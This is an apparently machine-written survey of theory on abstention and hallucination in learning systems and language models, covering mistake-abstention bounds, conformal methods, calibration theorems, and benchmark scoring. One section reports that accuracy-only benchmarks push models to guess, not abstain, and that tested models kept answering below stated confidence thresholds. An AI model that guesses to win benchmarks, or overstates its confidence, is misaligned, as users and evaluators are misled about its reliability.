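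Suppose a drug works at every dose above an unknown threshold. An adversary can keep asking about doses between the highest known failure and the lowest known success, and a learner that must always answer can be wrong every time. A learner that abstains in this gap is never wrong, and it rarely abstains on clean questions. The nth clean dose can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier clean doses on its side. Because the clean doses are in random order, the chance of this is at most 2/n. Over a million clean questions, these chances add up to at most about 28 abstentions on average. Inserted questions can only narrow the gap, so they do not raise this bound.

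A learner that refuses ever to be wrong also fails when the drug works only between two unknown limits. Until it sees a dose that works, it has to abstain on every new dose, because any of them might lie in a very narrow effective range. A better strategy is to answer "no" for doses between two known failures. The learner then makes at most one mistake, which reveals where the effective range is.

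Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension d, provided that the learner knows the distribution of clean questions. Over T questions, their learner makes at most about d² log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both figures in November 2026 with a single measure of how much the learner still doesn't know. Let ρₖ be the probability that the rules still in play allow every possible pattern of answers to k random clean questions. The measure is

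$$\Theta=\rho_0+\beta\rho_1+\beta^2\rho_2+\dots+\beta^d\rho_d$$

where β is a number the learner chooses. For each new question, the learner works out what Θ would become if the answer were yes and if it were no. If both values are more than three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave Θ larger. If that answer is wrong, Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, there can be only so many mistakes:

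$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected clean abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}$$

The second bound holds because a question can leave Θ large under either answer only if its own answer is still open together with the answers to many sets of clean questions. The weights β, β² and so on ensure that a random clean question has this property with probability at most 2/β. With β = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension and abstains on at most two clean questions on average.

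### The price of not knowing what is normal

Knowing the exact distribution of clean questions is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions on clean questions must grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

The adversary divides a million questions into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws at random from its own 1,000 possible questions, only one of which has the answer "yes". One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary inserts all the others. Since the blocks look alike, any abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on a clean question. Answering "no" to a question that hasn't come up before is wrong about 1 time in 1,000, until the block's one "yes" appears. Whatever the learner does, it loses about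 1/1,000 per question on a fixed fraction of the questions, so its total loss is of order 1,000. A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognize the clean block and abstain on all the others without penalty.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee without this knowledge for every class with a finite VC dimension. Mistakes and clean abstentions both grew as T^(3/4), where T is the number of questions, or about 32,000 for a million questions. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off between the two if the adversary fixes its questions in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α and clean abstentions to order d × T^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better on both. The table shows this trade-off for a million questions and d = 1, ignoring constant factors.

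| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 32 |

So halving the number of mistakes doubles the number of clean abstentions. If a mistake is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary abstention, the best balance is about 100 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions.

All these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The drug's threshold is such a rule, but nobody has a comparable description of the correct answers to everything people ask a language model.

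### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods make no assumption about the true rule. They treat the system as a black box and use a set of past questions on which its answers have been checked. Given 999 such questions, each with a score for the system's uncertainty, a conformal method ranks the wrong answers from most to least confident and uses the 50th answer's uncertainty score as a threshold. The system then answers new questions only when its uncertainty is below that threshold.

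The system gives a wrong answer to the next question only if that answer ranks among the 50 most confident wrong answers in the combined set of 1,000 questions. If all orderings of the 1,000 questions are equally likely, the probability of this is at most 50/1,000. The chance that the system answers and is wrong is therefore at most 5%, however poor its uncertainty scores are.

The assumption that all orderings are equally likely is called exchangeability. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) proves that if the questions and their true answers are exchangeable, then so are the uncertainty scores and the verdicts on the system's answers. This holds for any deterministic model, uncertainty score and method of checking answers. But if all the past questions were about history and the next one is about law,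 the orderings are no longer equally likely and the 5% limit may not hold.

For this reason, setting a threshold on held-out questions doesn't guarantee that it will work in later use. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds this way but claims no conformal guarantee for them, citing a change in distribution as one case where such a guarantee could fail. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead treats a language model's decision to abstain as an adversarial bandit problem, a repeated game that doesn't require a fixed distribution.

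Even if exchangeability holds, the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system abstains on. If it answers only 10% of them, half of its answers could be wrong. The method also doesn't limit how often the system abstains. A model whose most confident answers are often wrong reaches its 50th wrong answer early, so the threshold is strict and it answers few questions.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

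In most of these theorems, a system can learn from its mistakes. Some mistakes don't allow this, such as when a self-driving car causes a fatal crash. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do.

The measure of success is the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one in each round. This is much stricter than the usual goal of a low average risk. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round has a low average, but it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe within a million rounds. To keep the total risk over those rounds to 0.1%, it needs an average risk per round of about one in a billion.

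In general, any agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The two worlds suggest that this is because acting alone is a gamble when what the agent has learned tells it nothing about a new situation. Plaut and co-authors therefore assume that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, and that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a class that is learnable in a standard sense. Under these assumptions, both their agent's total risk, beyond any risk in the mentor's own choices, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Unlike earlier guarantees of this kind, this one doesn't need a Bayesian prior.

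### The system that never answers

A system that never answers is never wrong, so a theorem that limits only mistakes makes safety trivial. Most of the theorems here also limit abstention, but they differ in which questions they count.

| Guarantee | Limit on abstention | Questions that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Knows what it knows" (Li and colleagues) | a fixed number | all |
| Batch of test questions (Goldwasser and colleagues) | a small share | those from the training source |
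| Stream, clean distribution known (Blanchard and colleagues) | two on average | clean ones |
| Stream, clean distribution unknown (Blanchard and colleagues) | order d × T^(1−α) | clean ones |
| Conformal abstention | none | |
| Asking for help (Plaut and co-authors) | a share that goes to zero | all |

A system that never answers would violate every limit in the table. But only the first and last rows limit abstention on unfamiliar questions, and both assume that the answers follow a rule the system can learn from a limited number of cases. If the answers to new questions are unrelated to the answers to old ones, a system that is rarely wrong has to abstain on nearly all the new questions.

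A system that rarely abstains overall can still abstain often for some users. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs have been far less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A program that abstained on unfamiliar faces would make fewer mistakes, but most of the people it refused to serve would be dark-skinned. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases. They recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning.

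## The statistical argument that calibrated language models hallucinate

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large sample. A model that does this well assigns each kind of text roughly the probability with which it occurs in the distribution the sample came from. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such a model must generate falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every statement in its training data is true. Their theorem does not establish how much later training can reduce that rate.

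### Facts seen only once

Suppose the training data include 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, drawn independently from a distribution in which some people appear far more often than others. In 200 of the statements, the person appears nowhere else in the 1,000. The *singleton rate*, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, is therefore 20%. In 1953, I. J. Good published Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. The estimate equals the singleton rate, so there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will give the birthday of someone who isn't in the 1,000.

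To see why, suppose one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random. It has a 20% chance of being a singleton, in which case the other 999 don't contain its fact. A new statement relates to all 1,000 in almost the same way, so the estimated chance that they don't contain its fact is also 20%. The Good–Turing estimate works for every distribution, but it needs a large sample. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 statements and within about half a point for a million.

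A model whose text probabilities match the training distribution must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training data. It can only spread this probability over all 365 dates, so about 19.9% of the statements it generates are false.

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a bound that holds with probability at least 99%. For n training statements,

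$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\times\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Miscalibration is zero if the statements to which the model gives any given probability z also have an average probability of z in the training distribution. The last term is 0.22 for 1,000 statements, which is more than the singleton rate in the example, but only 0.007 for a million. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes the bound useless. The bound becomes informative when falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of posts that report who ate what, when, where and why.

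The proof assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, so it doesn't cover facts that follow a rule. A model can learn to compare whole numbers, for example, so there is no statistical reason for it to get a new comparison wrong. Kalai and Vempala also point out that references to books and articles usually appear many times, since authors and institutions publicize them, so the theorem doesn't explain why language models have invented so many. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. More data won't necessarily help with facts that tend to appear only once, because in many power-law distributions the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the sample grows.

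### From judging texts to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The result connects generating text with deciding whether a given text is valid. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training distribution gives probability only to valid texts. Then for any model,

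$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is in E.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the error rate of a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Half of the classifier's test texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are random members of E.
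- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors.
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 people, whose birthdays all occur equally often in the training distribution. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. A model has learned 800 birthdays and states each with probability 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all the dates for the other 200 people, so each of those statements has probability 1/365,000. The classifier's threshold is 1/364,000, so it accepts only the 800 known birthdays.

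The classifier's only mistakes are the 200 true birthdays it rejects. They make up 20% of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The accepted texts have a total probability of 80% under both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem implies that at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7% of the statements the model generates are false, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

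1. Take a false text that the classifier accepts. It has probability 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Accepted false texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
2. The remaining mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Since valid texts get half their usual probability in the test, twice the contribution of these mistakes is the total probability of the rejected texts in the training distribution. Call this R.
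3. The model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least R − δ. The two totals for accepted texts differ by δ, and each distribution adds up to 1.
4. At most |V| of the rejected texts are valid, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates false texts from the rejected set with probability at least R − δ − |V|/|E|.

Adding together the false texts from steps 1 and 4 gives the theorem. The next table shows the theorem applied to four models of the town, with "I don't know" counted as a valid text.

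| Model | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the 800 known birthdays and guesses the rest | 20% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Gives every birthday statement the same probability | 100% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| States only the 800 known birthdays | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |
| Always outputs "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |

A model that states only what it knows never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is 20%. A small δ doesn't show that a model knows the facts, since δ is also zero for the model that treats all dates alike.

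The theorem covers any cause of misclassification, not just missing facts. A model that predicts each word from the two before it makes the same prediction after "out of" whether the sentence needs "her mind" or "his mind". If sentences about women and men are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A better model can remove errors like these, but it can't supply a birthday missing from the data.

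### Why pretraining makes δ small

Standard pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gives to a text) over the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every accepted text by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let P be the model's original total for the accepted texts and Q the training distribution's total. The loss changes by

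$$\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)P\bigr)-Q\ln s$$

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is P − Q, which has absolute value δ. If P is larger than Q, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, and if P is smaller than Q, a slightly larger s does. So if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the loss can be at a minimum only when δ is zero.

In the town, the model that states only the 800 known birthdays has P = 1 and Q = 0.8. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to 200 true statements that occur. Pretraining would push it to give some probability to the other 200 people's birthdays, and most of that probability would go to false dates.

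The argument depends on measuring the loss over the whole distribution. A model that only repeated its training sample could have the lowest possible loss on that sample without generating a falsehood. But it would be very bad at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can estimate δ if they know roughly the number of possible errors, |E|. They compare the share of training texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| with the share of the model's own texts above that threshold.

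### Bounds from the singleton rate

For facts like birthdays, the general theorem leads back to the singleton rate. Suppose each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so that knowing other people's birthdays is no help. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is now the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions, divided by N. If w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with probability at least 99%,

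$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Training can't depend on an answer missing from the data, so for a person whose birthday never appeared, the proof can treat the true date as drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random false date with probability k/365. The test weights these two mistakes equally, so the average error rate is one half, whatever k is. Twice the error rate for such a person is therefore 1, so 2 × err_iiv is at least roughly the probability that a new example answers a question the data never answered. By the Good–Turing estimate, this probability is close to the singleton rate.

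No proof could raise the bound by much, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm with δ = 0 that nearly meets it. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data. For questions the data doesn't answer, it gives "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table shows both bounds for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

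| Training examples | Every model's error rate is at least | The algorithm's error rate is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 61% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The algorithm abstains on an unfamiliar person's birthday only as often as writers do, whether or not it has learned the date. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore isn't a full solution, because the model learns how often other people abstain rather than when it lacks the answer itself.

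The bound sets no useful minimum on the error rate for the capitals of countries, because they appear many times in any large collection of text and their singleton rate is close to zero. Models rarely get them wrong. The bound also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and think error rates may be higher when the assumption doesn't hold. They could also be lower, for example if users ask mainly about famous people.

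### Which kind of calibration the theorem needs

These theorems concern the calibration of a system's text probabilities, not of the confidence it states in its answers, and the 2026 theorem requires calibration at only one threshold, 1/|E|. Suppose a system in the town example states 100% confidence in its answers about the 800 birthdays it knows and replies "I don't know" about the other 200. It never hallucinates, and its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated because all the answers it gives are correct. But its text probabilities are miscalibrated, with a δ of 20%, because the training distribution always gives a date.

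This point is easy to miss because "calibrated" is often used in the papers without specifying which kind is meant. Kalai and colleagues remark that models should be poorly calibrated after later training, since they should no longer hallucinate. The theorem implies only that a model's text must stop imitating the training distribution if the model is to avoid hallucinating. It does not imply that the model must misreport its uncertainty, which a reader could conclude by taking the remark to be about stated confidence.

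Kalai and Vempala warned in 2024 that their result should "*not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The 2025 preprint adds a simple counterexample, a program that looks up answers to the questions in its database, uses a calculator for well-formed arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI wrote in a post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain." Vempala said in a 2025 talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

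The press often gave the impression that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint cites a 2024 *Scientific American* article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" and a 2025 *Nature* news feature with a similar headline, alongside a proof from computability theory. *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* (Ha, 2025), TechCrunch's report on the preprint, described hallucination as a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated". OpenAI's post did call hallucination a fundamental challenge, but the permanent limit it described was on accuracy, which it said would never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. A system that abstains on those questions can have an accuracy below 100% and still never hallucinate.

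A system that avoids hallucination in this way can answer fewer questions. In the town, a system that never risks a false date can answer at most 80% of them. The database-and-calculator program shows that a system can avoid hallucinating, but such a program would be far less useful than a language model.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory with training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

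This supports the direction of the prediction, but the hallucination rate was only about half the singleton rate. That is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied between models, so they used the bound as a guide and didn't try to fit it as a formula. Bigram models can also produce a false record by joining parts of true ones, which is a fault of the model and would happen even if no fact were missing from the data.

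Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model miscalibrated. Using the smaller T5 model and data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination stayed higher.

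The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it generated those facts more often and unfamiliar ones less often. This moves it towards the model of the town that states only facts it has learned. In the GPT-2 models, however, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition increased it. Both results are consistent with the theorem, under which a hallucination rate well below the singleton rate requires miscalibration, but miscalibration doesn't necessarily lower the rate. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They also used small models and simple facts, so the size of the effect in a large modern model is unknown.

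### Tests that reward guessing

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests measure only accuracy, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Whatever a model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because guessing is still better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

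Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain factual errors.

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how accuracy can mislead. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, designed SimpleQA to grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and wanted models to leave questions unanswered when unsure. But developers often report only the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues ran the questions once as written and once with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only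 correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It therefore scored lower on the plain questions because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

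### Stating the scoring rule

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and it makes abstaining worthwhile below a certain confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. They want the main benchmarks to adopt it because separate hallucination tests attract much less attention. A single model can adapt to any stated penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best at some values and a bold one at others. The preprint uses "behavioral calibration" to mean abstaining at the right times at every stated threshold. Testers can check this by counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a confidence percentage.

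In February 2026, they tried open rubrics on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether a test would favour a model that used a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the result without the check and then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

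| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score when told errors cost 0 | Score when told errors cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

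When no rule was stated, the check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

When errors carry no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points under that rule therefore comes from having a second attempt. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

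The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's definite answers were correct, even though it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, that figure is 90%.

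The experiment shows which version of a model would score higher on a test. Researchers still need to test the larger claim by measuring how much less models would hallucinate if developers trained and selected them with open rubrics.

### Would users accept it, and what would it cost?

Wei Xing raised two practical objections in The Conversation in 2025. Users may reject a system that often abstains, and checking answers costs computation.

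How often a system abstains is partly a matter of choice. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the plain questions unanswered but only 1.5% when told to guess, so the same model can serve people who want a best guess and people who need to avoid errors. Instead of abstaining, an unsure system can also give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, or ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Developers therefore have to choose a default, and if users prefer confident answers, competition could push that default towards guessing even if benchmarks improved.

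The objection about computing costs clearly applies to the consistency check, which needs two answers and a judgement where an ordinary reply needs one answer. The main experiment cost $2,779 to run, mostly because the models produced long reasoning. OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. OpenAI also notes that a model with some ability in Māori has to work out how confident it should be. This second case is harder. Training a model to estimate its own uncertainty could remove the need to generate a second answer to every question, though the training would also take computation.

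## The worst-case arguments that every language model hallucinates

The singleton bound depends on how rare facts are in the training data. Another family of theorems applies to every language model that a computer can run, whatever its training data. The proofs adapt arguments from the 1930s about what programs cannot compute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the best known of these theorems and concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

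### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes any text as a question and always returns some text as its answer. The paper assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives something other than the correct answer to at least one question.

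The proof starts with a numbered list of models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. A program must be able to write out the list. All current models fit on such a list because their running time is limited. The proof also numbers the questions and chooses the correct answers so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on.

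| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | no | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the bold cells form a diagonal. The adversary that makes rain fall whenever the forecast is below 50% uses the same method.

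Since an answer can be any text, the correct answer to question 3 can differ from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3. If the correct answer to every question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, then model 3 is wrong on question 3 and every later question, and each model on the list makes infinitely many errors. The argument also works for a list of one model, so for every computable model, there is some choice of correct answers that makes it wrong infinitely often.

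The proof starts with a fixed set of models and then constructs a ground truth that each of them gets wrong somewhere. The theorem therefore applies even to a calculator program that answers every addition question correctly, because the proof can construct a world where 2 + 2 is not 4. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate. That doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that each model is wrong in some conceivable world, which need not be ours.

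For some real questions, though, a model that must answer will fail. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can say correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Whether a program stops doesn't depend on the model being asked. Xu and colleagues also list problems that take too long to solve for models with limited running time. One is to write out every string of n letters using a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, so no model could finish, but a model could truthfully reply that the list is too long.

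The proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions. They maintain only that any answer it does give to a question from outside its training data is false in some possible world, which is also true of the calculator's answers.

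They also concede that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to systems with outside sources of knowledge, such as search engines and databases. This concedes too much, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a single computable program, so the diagonal argument applies to it. The argument fails only if the source can supply new information about the truth, as a person or a measurement can.

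### Undecidability at every stage

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) claims that hallucination has a nonzero probability at every stage, from training to fact-checking, but several steps of its argument fail.

Banerjee and colleagues first consider a model that states that there are facts beyond those in its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination because nothing in the training data can verify it. But a true statement is not a hallucination in the usual sense. Training data is undoubtedly incomplete, but this shows only that there will always be questions on which a model should abstain.

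They then argue that no program can determine whether a model will retrieve the right fact. In their proof, they confuse a program that accepts only a given text with one that accepts that text and perhaps others. One can repair the proof by first modifying the program to reject every other text. But the repaired proof shows only that no single method can predict the behaviour of all programs. Particular programs can still be reliable, as a lookup table is.

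The argument about text generation has the same flaw. Banerjee and colleagues start from the fact that no method can determine for every model whether it will stop generating. They infer that a model can't predict what it will generate, and therefore that it could generate anything. A program that always prints "I don't know" and stops is a counterexample. A model also doesn't have to predict its answer to avoid stating a falsehood, since it can write a draft and check it before replying.

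### Questions that no error-free system can cover

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, lets the system answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", and asks how many questions it can answer "yes" or "no" without ever being wrong.

Suppose A and B are sets of questions with no question in common, and a system should answer "yes" to everything in A and "no" to everything in B. If it does, the set of questions to which it answers "yes" contains all of A and nothing from B. This set separates A from B, and running the system shows whether a question belongs to it. But some pairs of sets are *computably inseparable*, which means that no program can decide membership in any set that separates them. For such a pair, no computable system can answer every question in both sets correctly, even if it may abstain on all other questions.

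The standard example comes from formal theories of arithmetic. Let A be the set of sentences that the theory proves and B the set of sentences whose negations it proves. If the theory is consistent, no sentence is in both sets. Many sentences are in neither, and the system may abstain on all of those. Imamura cites a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan for the fact that A and B are computably inseparable.

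Gödel's methods can produce a self-referential sentence of arithmetic, G, that means "this system does not answer 'yes' to G". The system always replies after finitely many steps, and tracing those steps gives a proof, within the theory, of what the system replied.

- If the system answers "yes", the theory can prove that it did, which refutes G. The system has said "yes" to a refutable sentence.
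- If it answers "no" or abstains, the theory can prove that it didn't say "yes", which proves G. The system has failed to say "yes" to a provable sentence.

An error-free system must therefore abstain on G, although anyone who watches it abstain can prove G. Adding G to a table of exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because the result is a new system with a new sentence of the same kind. An error-free system must abstain on infinitely many provable or refutable sentences. If there were only finitely many, adding all their answers to the table would produce a system that contradicts the theorem.

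The theorem assumes the system always replies. A program that searches through all possible proofs could say "yes" when it finds a proof of the sentence and "no" when it finds a refutation. It would never be wrong and would eventually answer every question in A and B. But on a sentence in neither set it would run forever, and a user couldn't tell whether the search would ever end. If the program abstains after a time limit, it always replies but misses the sentences whose proofs take too long to find. Imamura also shows that there are harder pairs of sets that even a system allowed to run forever can't cover.

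Some theories don't have this obstacle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence in it is provable. The same is true of a standard theory of the real numbers. But decidable problems can still take too long to solve in practice. Xu and colleagues include Presburger arithmetic on their list because the time needed to decide a sentence can grow doubly exponentially with its length. A system with limited time would have to abstain on some sentences to avoid errors.

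Imamura doesn't estimate how often a real system would have to abstain. The proof uses peculiar sentences, and the theorem would hold even if nobody ever asked a system about one.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument and strengthens it. It constructs a single set of correct answers on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often, whereas in the earlier proof the correct answers depended on the list of models. But infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one about once in a million questions.

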